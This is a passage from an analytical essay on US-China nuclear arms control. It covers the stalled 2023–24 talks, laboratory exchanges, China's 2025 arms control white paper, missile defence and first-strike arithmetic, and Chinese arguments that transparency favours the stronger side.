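American officials reply that these measures exist for rivals, who need them much more than friends do. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that they could make accidental escalation between rivals less likely. Jake Sullivan, then US national security adviser, offered in June 2023 to talk to China about nuclear weapons "without preconditions". In January 2024 he said the aim was to correct misperceptions and avoid "major surprises" (quoted in *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over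 Taiwan arms sales*, The Spokesman-Review). Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, made a broader case in her Senate testimony, counting crisis communications and launch notices among the tools that make all countries more secure (Jenkins, 2024).

The American reply contains two claims, and the first is stronger. It is that countries need the measures most when they don't trust each other. This seems right for accidents, because false alarms can happen even when relations are good and are more dangerous when they are bad. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline when neither had much confidence in the other's intentions. The second claim is that the measures create trust. China's border agreements offer some support for this, since Beijing itself credits them with good results. But China and its neighbours were also negotiating an end to their border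 disputes at the time, so it is hard to tell how much the military measures contributed.

Washington hasn't always followed its own advice either. Under President Biden, it held three meetings of a strategic stability dialogue with Moscow, then broke the dialogue off after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association. An invasion may be a much better reason than an arms sale, but in both cases a government stopped talking about nuclear risks because of what the other had done elsewhere.

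Americans also have trouble trusting China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. *Seeking China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Stability*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of an unofficial dialogue in Beijing in 2015, traces American experts' doubts to the Soviet Union, which had made the same promise. Soviet war plans that came to light after the Cold War showed that the promise was a lie. The Chinese experts mostly asked about intentions. They wanted to know whether Washington saw China as a major nuclear power to deter or as a large "rogue" state, and where Japan's alliance with the United States was heading.

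According to the American account, the Chinese experts seemed sincere about no first use. Their sincerity doesn't guarantee that China will keep to the policy, because they do not give the orders and a later leader could change it. But it helps explain why each side keeps making offers the other doesn't want. Americans discount Beijing's promise about its intentions because they cannot check it. Washington proposes procedures instead, and these carry little weight in Beijing because they don't establish what the United States intends.

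### The laboratory exchanges and the Cox Report

Chinese experts dispute that China has been the reluctant side. Li Bin's Brookings essay describes a history in which China repeatedly opened up and American politics interfered.

In the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around various facilities at its weapons laboratory and nuclear test site. Li calls this an active measure to build trust. The United States had indicated it would host Chinese scientists at the Nevada Test Site in return, but then refused. According to Li, Chinese organisers have worried ever since that Washington will block its half of any reciprocal arrangement.

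In the mid-1990s, the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories began a more regular programme of technical exchanges. These were not always directly about strategic stability, but Li thinks it valuable that the people who looked after the two arsenals knew each other. The programme ended after a select committee of the US House of Representatives, chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China in May 1999 of stealing American nuclear weapon designs. Chinese scientists then also found it harder to get US visas. Scientists on both sides tried to revive the exchanges under George W. Bush and Obama. Li says they failed because the American side would not acknowledge that the earlier exchanges had been "mutually beneficial".

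In September 2018 Washington imposed sanctions, including visa bans, on the Chinese military's Equipment Development Department and its leaders. The department and the units under it supply much of the expertise for dialogues on strategic stability.

The official American account of these years is about espionage. The Cox committee thought that China had taken secrets on the most advanced US warheads. US intelligence agencies were more careful in a damage assessment a month before the committee published. They judged that spying had probably sped up China's weapons programme, but did not know whether China had obtained design documents or blueprints. Even this assessment made contact between weapons laboratories look risky, and few American officials would have wanted to sign a statement that both sides had gained from such contact. Washington said the 2018 sanctions were to punish the department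 for buying Russian military equipment, which had nothing to do with nuclear dialogue.

Li records how angry the Cox Report made Chinese scholars but does not discuss whether any of the alleged spying took place. He also does not give the American reason for refusing the visit to Nevada. China had opened its sites not long after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, which had led Washington to suspend military contacts. At the time, a tour of an American test site for Chinese weapons scientists would presumably have been hard to defend in Congress.

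That timing fits poorly with the argument that trust must come first. China showed foreigners some of its most sensitive places when political relations were poor, and by Li's account it did so to create trust. American officials now recommend the same order, with contact before trust. The way the contacts ended supports the Chinese argument better, because one burst of political suspicion in Washington stopped several years of useful technical exchange. A Chinese official who remembers 1999 could reasonably conclude that such contacts last only as long as politics allows.

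### The talks of November 2023

On 6 November 2023, Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, a US assistant secretary of state, in Washington. *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023) describes this as their governments' first meeting on nuclear arms control in nearly five years. Stewart's delegation asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces. It also proposed notices of missile launches, a crisis hotline and ways to avoid clashes in space (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*). The State Department later called these "common-sense steps" in a statement to Semafor (*China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control*).

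The Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout gives a very different account of the meeting. It lists the non-proliferation treaty, export controls, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the security of outer space, and calls for respect for each side's sovereignty, security and development interests. It does not mention a hotline or launch notices. A senior US official said the next day that the Americans had learned nothing new about China's force.

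Xi and Biden met near San Francisco nine days after the talks. According to the White House, they agreed to continue working-level consultations, including on arms control. No second round took place. On 15 May 2024, Jenkins told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that China had declined another meeting and had given no "substantive response" to the American proposals.

China had its own proposal, on no first use. When a senator asked about it, Jenkins said she knew of it but that other parts of the government would have to consider it. She also questioned how the policy fitted with China's build-up. Judging from her testimony, neither government had properly answered the other.

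Two months later, China explained why it would hold off on a new round of consultations. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, Lin said that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan and had done other things that damaged China's core interests and the trust between the two countries (translated as "political mutual trust" in an AFP report carried by SpaceWar). This had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" for the consultations. Lin said that China remained ready to communicate, but that the United States "must respect China's core interests and create necessary conditions for dialogue and exchange".

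The State Department replied on the same day that tying nuclear talks to Taiwan "undermines strategic stability", using the phrase in its American sense. Chinese analysts responded in Global Times' *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024) that Washington, not Beijing, was undermining strategic stability.

*China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) lists the packages for Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting: $300 million of electronics and support in December, another $75 million in February, and in June $300 million of aircraft parts and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions. Congress also provided $2 billion in military financing in April. Jenkins had already reported the refusal in May, so only the approvals before June could explain it.

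Gregory Kulacki, who follows Chinese nuclear policy for the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks Beijing suspended the talks over more than arms sales. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Kulacki (2024) also points to tariffs, technology controls and the American habit of calling China a "strategic competitor". He describes a Track 2 meeting in Shanghai in March 2024, where Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led the Chinese group. One Chinese veteran of these dialogues told Kulacki's organisation that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone. A summary of the Chinese participants' views went to senior officials, and Kulacki thinks it highly likely that this summary influenced the suspension, though that is informed guesswork. He also overstates Lin's position by having him call mutual trust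 a "necessary condition" for talks, when Lin only asked Washington to create "necessary conditions" and left them vague.

### Principle or bargaining tactic

China does not seem to have treated respect for its core interests as a strict condition for talks. It came to Washington in November 2023, although the Biden administration had told Congress that August that it would, for the first time, pay for arms for Taiwan through a military financing programme normally meant for sovereign states. The suspension was also only partial. Chinese and American delegations discussed the risks of AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the day before Jenkins testified, and the two defence ministers met in Singapore on 31 May with nuclear concerns on the agenda. China also gave the United States its launch notice that September, although Washington had conceded nothing on Taiwan.

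China also lost little by holding off, because the United States was asking it for more openness and offering no limits on missile defences or anything else that Chinese strategists fear. A government that wants a meeting less than the other side does can demand concessions for attending, and Beijing would have seen from US officials' public complaints that they placed some value on the meeting.

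But Chinese officials have long spoken this way, including in settings where they had little to gain from it. Li Jinzhang called trust a precondition in 2009, a month after a successful summit, when he was asking for more cooperation. Zhao's account of what the leaders want from Washington suggests they believe political hostility is the real danger. The disappointment Kulacki reports from Shanghai does not seem to be a negotiating position.

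The events of 2026 fit either reading. Trump adopted Xi's formula first, and the AI incident channel and the three-way dialogue on nuclear risks followed. One would expect roughly this order under the trust-first argument, but also if Beijing had simply been holding out for a concession. Any trust behind the formula must be thin, because, as Liu showed, the two governments meant different things by it. Yet Beijing seems to have relaxed another of its conditions. The Arms Control Association noticed that Xi's November statement left out China's traditional demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their arsenals before China joins arms control.

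Chinese leaders probably do believe that politics comes first, but they apply the principle when it suits them, deciding case by case whether an American action has damaged trust badly enough to stop a particular conversation. For Washington, this means that a Chinese refusal to talk is rarely final, but also that China could suspend any dialogue it has agreed to. The next large US arms sale to Taiwan will be a fair test of whether China will continue the new dialogue after such an action.

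### The 2021 paper on military AI

The Foreign Ministry used the same vocabulary for AI before the two governments had any dialogue on the subject. On 13 December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, presented a position paper in Geneva to a review conference of the UN convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiaries. He called the paper China's first proposal for regulating military AI, according to Xinhua (2021).

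The ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) asks countries, especially major ones, to develop military AI prudently and not to seek "absolute military advantage". It also asks them to prevent strategic miscalculation, the "undermining of strategic mutual trust", the escalation of conflicts, and damage to global strategic balance and stability.

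The ministry does not explain how AI would undermine trust. Since it raises this concern right after warning about absolute advantage, it seems to be worried mainly about what a country is trying to achieve with AI. It discusses malfunctions separately, under technological security, where it wants humans to control weapon systems and be able to suspend them at any time.

The ministry does not make trust a precondition in this paper. It expects the effort to regulate military AI to "help promote mutual trust among countries", which is close to the American argument for nuclear risk reduction. It still makes political demands, opposing "overstretching the notion of national security" and calling on countries to remove "man-made barriers" in science and technology, an apparent reference to American technology controls. The Chinese delegation attended the Geneva talks in May 2024 and stayed,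 though it criticised US limits on exports of computer hardware for AI.

Lonergan quotes the list of dangers as evidence that Beijing shares American concerns about AI and escalation. Beijing does share them, but Lonergan recommends better communication between the two rivals, while the ministry's first request is that the stronger military powers hold back.

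## Strategic balance and the problem of unequal arsenals

Chinese officials often appeal to "global strategic balance and stability" when they ask stronger powers to hold back, as the Foreign Ministry did in its 2021 paper on military AI. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, a white paper published by the State Council Information Office in November 2025, uses the same phrase about nuclear weapons. It calls promoting this balance one of the "key missions" of arms control, and uses the phrase to object to American missile defences and to argue for a mutual pledge of no first use. It never defines the phrase.

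### Balance, parity and mutual vulnerability

Chinese officials and officers seem to use "strategic balance" to mean a distribution of power in which no state can disarm or coerce another. This balance depends on more than warheads. According to a 2013 Chinese military textbook quoted by Zhao, a state deters in peacetime by using its whole national power, especially its strategic forces, to "maintain strategic balance with the enemy" over a long period.

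Parity, meaning equal numbers of weapons, is neither sufficient nor necessary for strategic balance. If two countries each have 500 exposed missiles, they have parity, but whichever fires first can disarm the other. A country with 300 well-hidden missiles is far from parity with a rival that has 3,000, but the rival may still be unable to disarm it.

Mutual vulnerability comes closer to balance, since neither side can disarm the other if both can retaliate. But balance also rules out coercion. Li Bin has long argued that Americans' belief in their nuclear superiority emboldens Washington in its general dealings with China. According to Zhao, Li thinks that even China's traditional small arsenal was largely an attempt to contain this effect, a strategy he calls "counter-nuclear coercion". On this view, the two countries could be mutually vulnerable without being in balance, because the United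 States could still press harder over Taiwan or trade if it felt superior.

Balance is much harder to measure than parity or vulnerability because analysts can count warheads and estimate how many would survive an attack, but only Chinese leaders can say whether they feel coerced.

### How a smaller force deters

Some Chinese authors see an *asymmetric stability* in relations with Washington. It depends on enough of the smaller force surviving an attack to do unbearable damage in return. China's first leaders thought about nuclear weapons this way. Zhang reports that Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany. Premier Zhou Enlai had said a year earlier that China's force "should not be large". If destroying a few cities is enough to deter, China doesn't need to add warheads whenever its rival does, because the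 rival still has the same number of cities.

Xi seems to have kept part of this thinking. In 2012 he reportedly called for "asymmetric strategic counterbalance capabilities" against a strong enemy. Zhao finds the phrase vague, but thinks it means using strategic weapons against an enemy's weakest points without necessarily matching its numbers. Sun Mingfu, a professor at the Rocket Force's command college, has written that China could still "make a strong enemy hesitate" without numerical equality. In 2022 General Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, paired "asymmetrical counterbalancing" with "selective development", which suggests he was not describing a plan to match the United States weapon for weapon.

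The rival's forces still matter because they determine how many of the smaller side's missiles survive a first strike and how many of the survivors get past its defences. The numbers below are illustrative and do not estimate either country's forces. They are based on the assumptions that a first strike destroys 90 per cent of a country's missiles and that the attacker needs four interceptors to stop each surviving missile.

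| | Force of 20 missiles | Force of 300 missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed in the first strike | 18 | 270 |
| Surviving | 2 | 30 |
| Interceptors needed to stop the survivors | 8 | 120 |
| Interceptors needed if there was no first strike | 80 | 1,200 |

Eight interceptors could stop only 2 of 20 incoming missiles, so they would be almost useless to a country that had not struck first, but after a successful first strike they could stop the entire retaliation. A defence far too small to protect a country from an ordinary attack could therefore still tempt its leaders to strike first. In Schelling's terms, the interceptors raise *Q*, the chance that a surprise attack succeeds.

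Interceptors also miss. If each has an even chance of hitting and the misses are independent, four interceptors stop a given missile about 94 per cent of the time. An attacker that fires four at each surviving missile has an 88 per cent chance of stopping both survivors from the small force, but only about a 14 per cent chance of stopping all 30 from the large one, even with the 120 interceptors this requires. The attacker might therefore risk striking the small force but would be very unlikely to risk striking the large one.

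Chinese experts object to missile defence mainly because the United States could combine it with a first strike. In a joint statement in 2019, China and Russia complained only briefly that American defences would harm the "strategic balance". Their statement of May 2025 was much more specific, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique*. They described a scenario in which the United States attacks their nuclear forces with precise conventional weapons, or with a mixture of nuclear and other weapons, and then uses its defences to intercept a "radically weakened retaliatory strike".

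Golden Dome would expand American ground-based interceptors, sensors and command systems, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. The Chinese government accuses Washington of seeking to put weapons in space. The number of interceptors, shown in the last rows of the table, could keep rising, which makes planning difficult for China.

Building more missiles is only one possible response. If half of 60 missiles survive, 30 remain, the same number as if a tenth of 300 survive. Mobile launchers and secrecy about numbers help more missiles survive, while decoys and extra warheads force the defender to use more interceptors per missile. Because these alternatives exist, China's decision to build hundreds of silos is relevant to the argument about its motives.

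### The white paper of November 2025

The 2025 document is China's third white paper on arms control, after those of 1995 and 2005, and its first statement of nuclear policy since the rapid expansion became public, according to Centro Diritti Umani's *The Chinese white paper on arms control in the “new era”*. In its main complaints, China accuses "a certain country", without naming the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" through a massive stockpile, alliances in Asia, forward-based intermediate-range missiles and a global missile defence.

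They also list the capabilities China is improving: early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. Most of these would change the results in the table. Better survivability would leave more missiles after a first strike, and better penetration would require more interceptors to stop each one. Early warning and rapid response could let China launch before its silos are hit, although the government doesn't say it plans to. It gives no numbers and does not mention the new silo fields.

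The Chinese government wants disarmament to proceed by "gradual reduction towards a downward balance", with undiminished security for all. It says the countries with the largest arsenals should go first, with cuts that are "drastic and substantive", legally binding, irreversible and verifiable. All nuclear-weapon states should then join multilateral negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government doesn't say how far the largest arsenals must fall before that point, or whether anything besides cuts would help meet those conditions.

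It seems reasonable for the United States and Russia to cut first, because their arsenals are much larger. But China asks for verification of their cuts without offering to limit the growth of its own arsenal in the meantime, so the United States would have to reduce its forces while China's kept expanding.

China's main proposal for binding all five recognised nuclear powers equally is a mutual pledge of no first use. It sent the other four a draft treaty in January 1994, and in July 2024 it again proposed either a treaty or a political statement. The government says such a pledge would promote "global strategic balance and stability". This makes sense in the illustration, where an American president who kept the pledge would never launch the nuclear first strike that reduces 300 missiles to 30. But the pledge would not cover a conventional strike, which is half of what China and Russia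 said they feared in May 2025. Beijing also worries so much about American capabilities that it seems unlikely to shrink its force in return for an American promise.

The proposal may have a more political purpose. Clarke (2025) cites Zhao's view that Beijing promotes no first use because it wants the other nuclear powers, above all the United States, to acknowledge and commit to mutual vulnerability.

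Clarke concludes from the white paper as a whole that Beijing is "primarily focused on equalising the deterrence relationship" with the United States, and less on arms control or disarmament. Following Wu, he traces this focus to China's long experience as the weaker party. The Chinese government also says that nuclear forces, policies and security environments differ so much that "there are no measures to reduce nuclear risks that can be universally applied". To Clarke, this suggests that China is still unwilling to enter the kind of managed military relationship that Washington and Moscow built.

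The text mostly supports Clarke. Nearly every new restraint the Chinese government asks for would fall on the United States, including an end to global missile defences and forward missile deployments. But Clarke distinguishes a little too sharply between equalising deterrence and limiting arms, since a limit on American interceptors would do both, as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did for Moscow.

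A ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium in warheads, would be a better test of China's intentions. In the white paper, the government supports negotiating one at the UN's disarmament conference in Geneva, provided all the key countries take part. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's existing material might be enough for about 1,000 warheads by around 2030 and that a much larger force would need new production. Zhang thinks fissile material is a weaker constraint than people often assume. If Kristensen and colleagues are right, though, a ban would keep China's arsenal well below the current American stockpile, and a government determined to reach parity would have a strong reason to avoid or delay it.

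### The political explanation of the build-up

Zhao gives several reasons to doubt that American weapons are the main cause of China's nuclear expansion, though he accepts that more accurate US warheads, better sensors and missile defences worry Chinese planners.

He first considers the timing of China's expansion. American capabilities have improved gradually and fairly openly over decades. China did not greatly expand its force after President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, an ambitious missile defence programme, in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. It later began building three large silo fields at once, although it had usually introduced new weapons step by step.

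He also thinks silos are a poor way to counter interceptors. China could have spent the money on manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys, or launches from directions that American radars cover badly. Russia, which has the same worry, developed new types of delivery system, although it already had a large arsenal and New START limited its numbers.

Chinese experts also seem to have been as surprised by the silos as foreigners were. Shortly before satellite images revealed them, senior specialists, including military ones, were arguing that China's deterrent was still largely credible. State media then dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later described the modernisation as a matter of "reliability and safety". Zhao argues that if American weapons had caused the modernisation, Beijing would have had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington.

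Zhao puts more weight on the leaders' hope that a stronger arsenal will make Washington accept China as an equal. Xi calls this role "strategic counterbalance", and the idea behind it has a long history. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that without its bombs and satellites China could not have called itself an influential major power. In 1964 it would have been safer for Mao to delay China's first nuclear test until the country was closer to having a usable weapon, but he tested early, arguing that nuclear weapons served mainly to "scare people".

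On 31 December 2015, the day the Rocket Force was founded, Xi told it to strengthen "strategic counterbalance capabilities". In March 2021, as relations with Washington worsened, he told the military to "accelerate" work on its strategic deterrent. The word "accelerate" had not appeared in the plans published over the previous months. Zhao also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report in which a source close to Xi said that an inferior arsenal would only bring more American pressure.

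A larger arsenal may not have this effect. Zhao says senior officials never explain how it would work and Chinese experts do not examine the idea closely. American specialists ask how more warheads would persuade Washington to drop export controls or stop criticising the Communist Party. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads at its peak and still faced sanctions, proxy wars and political hostility until it collapsed. Taiwan is a more plausible case, because Washington might cancel an official visit there if it feared a crisis could turn nuclear.

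### The military explanation

Zhang argues that China has always sized its force against whichever country its leaders considered the main enemy. A plan approved in 1965 provided for four missiles, whose targets ranged from the Soviet Far East and American bases in Asia to Moscow and the continental United States. After Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969, China reordered the programme around the Soviet threat and rushed the warhead for the DF-3 missile into production before a proof test.

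By the 1980s Chinese leaders judged that they could strike back at Soviet cities, and they stopped building warheads and producing fissile material. Their arsenal could do very little damage to the United States, which was almost an ally at the time. According to Zhang, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and found that its arsenal was poorly suited to this adversary. American missile defences and *counterforce* weapons, which target an enemy's nuclear forces, made the problem worse.

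This answers Zhao's point about timing quite well. China had little reason to match the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 if it did not expect to fight the United States. By Zhang's dates, the same reasoning applies to 2002, but less well, because the two countries had already had serious crises by then.

The military explanation can also account for the silos. Zhao himself says that having many of them may help prevent a disarming strike. An attacker that assigned two warheads to each of the 320 desert silos would use 640, more than a third of the warheads the United States now deploys. Even an empty silo would absorb warheads if the attacker could not tell it was empty. Silos therefore help with the first half of the threat that China and Russia described, the disarming strike that would precede the use of interceptors.

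Chinese experts' surprise is weak evidence about motive, since by Zhao's account most of them know little about nuclear decisions and may not have known what the military feared. Beijing has become more willing to blame American weapons. The 2025 white paper connects missile defence with threats to China's security, but it still does not acknowledge how fast the arsenal has grown. Golden Dome can't explain the original decision, since Xi's government chose a larger force and dug the silos years before Trump announced the system.

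Zhao's argument is stronger on the speed of the buildup. Silos are quick to build, especially for a country with China's construction industry, and he takes the choice of silos as a sign that Xi wanted more missiles soon and cared less that mobile missiles are more likely to survive an attack. He mentions reports of missiles filled with water and silo lids that would not open. Corruption may explain these faults, but so may pressure to meet tight deadlines. A planner worried only about retaliation would have less use for a force that looked strong but did not work.

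The two explanations overlap more than the debate over them suggests. Zhao, like Zhang, sees the years of the military reforms, 2015–16, as a turning point. Choosing a main adversary is a political judgement, so politics has a large role in Zhang's account as well. If Xi thought in 2021 that war with the United States had become more likely, he would have wanted a more survivable force for military reasons too. The fear of a disarming strike probably explains why China wanted hundreds of long-range missiles when it once made do with about twenty, while Xi's political aims do more to explain why it built so many so quickly.

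The difference between Zhang's and Zhao's views matters most for US policy. Zhang expects the eventual size of China's force to depend heavily on the missile defences and counterforce weapons that the United States builds. If Zhao is right, US restraint in weapons would help less unless Beijing also believed that Washington accepted it as a peer.

### When the balance would be good enough

Clarke raises the possibility that Beijing will consider arms control with Washington only once it has at least parity. That would mean a long wait, since Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the current expansion will produce parity, and Zhang considers it impossible.

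Parity can mean more than equal numbers of warheads. When people pointed out in 2021 that China would still have far fewer, Lieutenant General Thomas Bussiere, then deputy head of US Strategic Command, replied that the command did not see the comparison as "purely a numbers game". It also considered which weapons were in the field and how ready they were. But China is also far behind on readiness, because it appears to keep nearly all its warheads separate from its missiles.

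Zhao finds no statement by senior Chinese leaders that they are seeking parity. He thinks they are probably expanding their arsenal while reviewing their security at intervals and deciding each time whether to continue. If so, talks with foreigners could influence the next decision, and Beijing may have no final number to disclose.

In the 1980s, China stopped building when its leaders thought they could retaliate against their main enemy, even though its arsenal was a small fraction of the Soviet one and no treaty limited it. That point is harder to reach against the United States, which is adding interceptors. Suppose Beijing wanted 20 missiles to get through in the earlier illustration. Against a fixed American defence of 40 interceptors, enough to stop 10 missiles, it would need 30 surviving missiles and so a force of 300. If the defence grew to 400 interceptors, it would need 120 surviving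 missiles and a force of 1,200. A Chinese leader who does not know how large Golden Dome will be cannot know how many missiles are enough, and has good reason not to accept a ceiling.

Zhao writes that Chinese strategists have become interested in answering a limited American nuclear attack in kind, for instance during a war over Taiwan, so that Beijing would not have to choose between doing nothing and destroying cities. The Pentagon thinks China is probably working on weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb. This interest could also raise the number of warheads China wants, because planners would have to adjust the force to the details of American strategy, and the old standard of being able to destroy a few cities would no longer limit its size.

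Trump gave a rare hint of Chinese terms on 19 November 2026, before he met Xi and Putin in Shenzhen. He told Fox News, according to the Arms Control Association, that the Chinese had said they would stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. He called this "a hard thing to do". Cutting 2,000 warheads from the usable US stockpile of about 3,700 would leave 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China has. If Washington could count its 1,342 retired warheads towards the total, it would have to give up only about 660 usable ones, leaving a stockpile almost five times the size of China's.

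Either version would be far from parity, so the offer is evidence against Clarke's suggestion if Trump reported it accurately. But no Chinese official has confirmed the offer, and Trump may have turned a debating point into a proposal. He also did not mention missile defence, which Chinese officials constantly complain about and would be very unlikely to leave out of a real negotiation.

AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. This applies to any agreement that would freeze current numbers, but less so to one that also limited American interceptors, because China would then gain something it cannot get by building up its own forces.

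Beijing already considers the balance good enough to talk about nuclear risks, as it agreed to do in Shenzhen. To accept limits on its own weapons, it would probably need to be confident that a substantial number of its missiles could survive an attack and get past any defence the United States was likely to build. If Washington agreed to limit its defences, China could have that confidence with far fewer warheads than the United States, perhaps with the 1,000 or so that the Pentagon expects it to have by 2030. Without such a limit, even 1,500 might not seem enough. On Zhao's argument, Chinese leaders must also believe that the United States has stopped trying to hold their country down, a condition that no inspector could verify.

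## The argument that transparency helps the stronger side

China's confidence that enough of its missiles would survive an attack rests partly on secrecy. Since the early 1990s, Chinese officials and scholars have argued that openness about weapons harms a weak country more than a strong one. Unlike the argument that trust must come first, this one depends mostly on facts about weapons and surveillance, so outsiders can test much of it.

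### The steps of the argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- A small nuclear force deters only if some of it could survive an attack.
- It is more likely to survive if the attacker does not know how many weapons there are or where they are.
- A large force needs this protection less, because part of it would survive even an attacker who knew everything.
- Equal disclosure therefore costs the smaller force more.

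Li Bin's Brookings essay describes how China came to depend on secrecy. China acquired long-range nuclear weapons in the 1980s, but so few that it could hardly count on any surviving a nuclear strike. It kept the number secret so that an enemy would be less sure of destroying them all, a practice called *quantitative ambiguity*.

*Certainty of Uncertainty* (Wu 2013) explains more fully why this might work. Wu defines assured retaliation as the ability to strike back even after a surprise attack. He sees four ways to achieve it: building a great many weapons, keeping at least one very quiet missile submarine at sea, holding silo missiles ready to launch on warning, or moving land-based missiles constantly and at random. In 2013 China did none of these. It had about 240 warheads by the estimate Wu used, its submarines were noisy, and it kept most of its warheads away from its missiles. Its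 retaliation was therefore uncertain, and its deterrent depended on the attacker's doubts.

On how much doubt is enough to deter an attack, Wu cites former British defence secretary Denis Healey's rule of thumb that a 5 per cent chance of American retaliation would deter the Russians but it would take 95 per cent to reassure the Europeans. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu also modelled nuclear exchanges between China and the Soviet Union in 1984, and between China and the United States in 2000 and 2010. He found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" in every case and concluded that China's standard for effective deterrence is very low.

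Under their arms control treaties, Washington and Moscow exchanged the numbers, coordinates and site diagrams of their long-range forces, and promised not to hide weapons in ways that impeded verification. They could do this safely because each had so many weapons. Wu thinks, however, that disclosing the locations of China's silos would weaken deterrence and stability.

Chinese officials have made the same case. A chapter by Wu in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, edited by Li and Zhao (2016), traces the official position to a 1991 working paper in which China told the UN that openness must not come at the expense of any state's security. Two years later Peng Qingyuan, a delegate from China's legislature, told an international conference that the countries with the largest and most advanced arsenals should disclose first. In *Fu Cong Interviewed by the Russian Newspaper Kommersant*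 (2020), a transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Fu, then head of the ministry's arms control department, said that because China's force is "extremely limited" and China will not use it first, the force must keep a "certain degree of ambiguity in terms of its numbers" to remain effective.

### An illustration with 20 and 300 missiles

An invented example shows where the argument is strong. Suppose an attacker has located 20 missiles and has a 0.9 probability of destroying each, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. Now suppose there is an even chance that the defender has 5 more missiles that the attacker has not found and cannot hit. The attacker can then destroy every missile only if those 5 do not exist, so the chance falls to about 6 per cent. The table also includes a more capable attacker, with a 0.99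 probability of destroying each located missile.

| Chance that no missile survives | 20 located missiles | 300 located missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.9, nothing hidden | 12% | close to zero |
| Probability of 0.9, even chance of 5 hidden | 6% | close to zero |
| Probability of 0.99, nothing hidden | 82% | 5% |
| Probability of 0.99, even chance of 5 hidden | 41% | 2% |

The larger force gains almost nothing from secrecy, as the argument predicts. The smaller force's gain depends on the attacker's strength. Against the weaker attacker, secrecy raises the chance that at least one missile survives from 88 to 94 per cent, and by Healey's rule 88 per cent was already far more than enough. Against the stronger attacker, it raises the chance from 18 to 59 per cent, which is a large gain, especially as a surviving missile must still get past missile defences.

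Hiding the size of an arsenal also helps most when the arsenal is small. If the defender has 25 missiles and the attacker has found 20, a believable announcement of the true figure would lower the attacker's chance of complete success to zero. A country with only the 20 missiles that the attacker has found is better off keeping quiet, so quantitative ambiguity is partly a bluff.

A country with 25 missiles might still prefer to keep that number secret. If it announced the number, its enemy may want proof, which could mean showing where the missiles are. Enemy intelligence services would also learn from the announcement how many missiles they still had to find. Wu's chapter lists both exact numbers and locations as information that a rival could use to plan a disarming strike, but revealing locations is much more dangerous.

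### Intentions and capabilities

Fu disputed that China was secretive. He called it the most transparent nuclear-weapon state about doctrine, because its no-first-use pledge is unconditional, and said he could not see how it could be clearer.

This reflects a distinction between openness about intentions, meaning when and why a country would use its weapons, and openness about capabilities, meaning how many it has, where they are and what they can do. *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons* (Li 2015) reports the traditional Chinese view that intentions matter more. Wu's chapter supports this view by arguing that hostility must be what makes a weapon threatening, since Washington worries about North Korea's nuclear weapons but not about Britain's. In 2009 Major General Qian Lihua, who ran the defence ministry's foreign affairs office, called openness about strategic intent the most important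 kind.

Americans do not dispute that intentions matter, but they doubt that a declaration reveals them. Brendan Mulvane, a Western analyst quoted in Wu's chapter, argues that intentions can change much faster than armed forces and that governments may lie about their intentions. American experts also remember the Soviet Union's false promise of no first use. *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (Cheng 2025) reports that Admiral Charles Richard, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2021 that he could drive "a truck through the no first use policy".

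Cheng, who wrote her study at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, is less dismissive than Richard. She finds that China still appears to follow the policy in its doctrine and operations, but she thinks Chinese leaders would probably consider abandoning it if they faced a threat to their existence. Nuclear planners worry about that situation, so even an American who believes the pledge today has good reason to want more information.

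The best evidence for the pledge concerns capabilities. A country that stores its warheads away from its missiles would find it hard to launch a surprise attack, and outsiders take China's practice of doing so as a sign that the pledge is sincere. If China moved more warheads onto missiles without explanation, the pledge would look less credible. Beijing could support its claims about intentions by disclosing more about readiness, but an enemy might exploit information about how long Chinese crews need to prepare a launch.

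China's recent buildup weakens Mulvane's claim that forces change slowly. By Zhang's and Kristensen's estimates, China's stockpile has more than doubled since 2019. The no-first-use pledge gave foreign governments no warning of this growth, and a truthful stockpile figure for 2019 wouldn't have either. They lacked information about China's plans, and according to Wu's chapter, Beijing hardly ever discusses how its force will develop.

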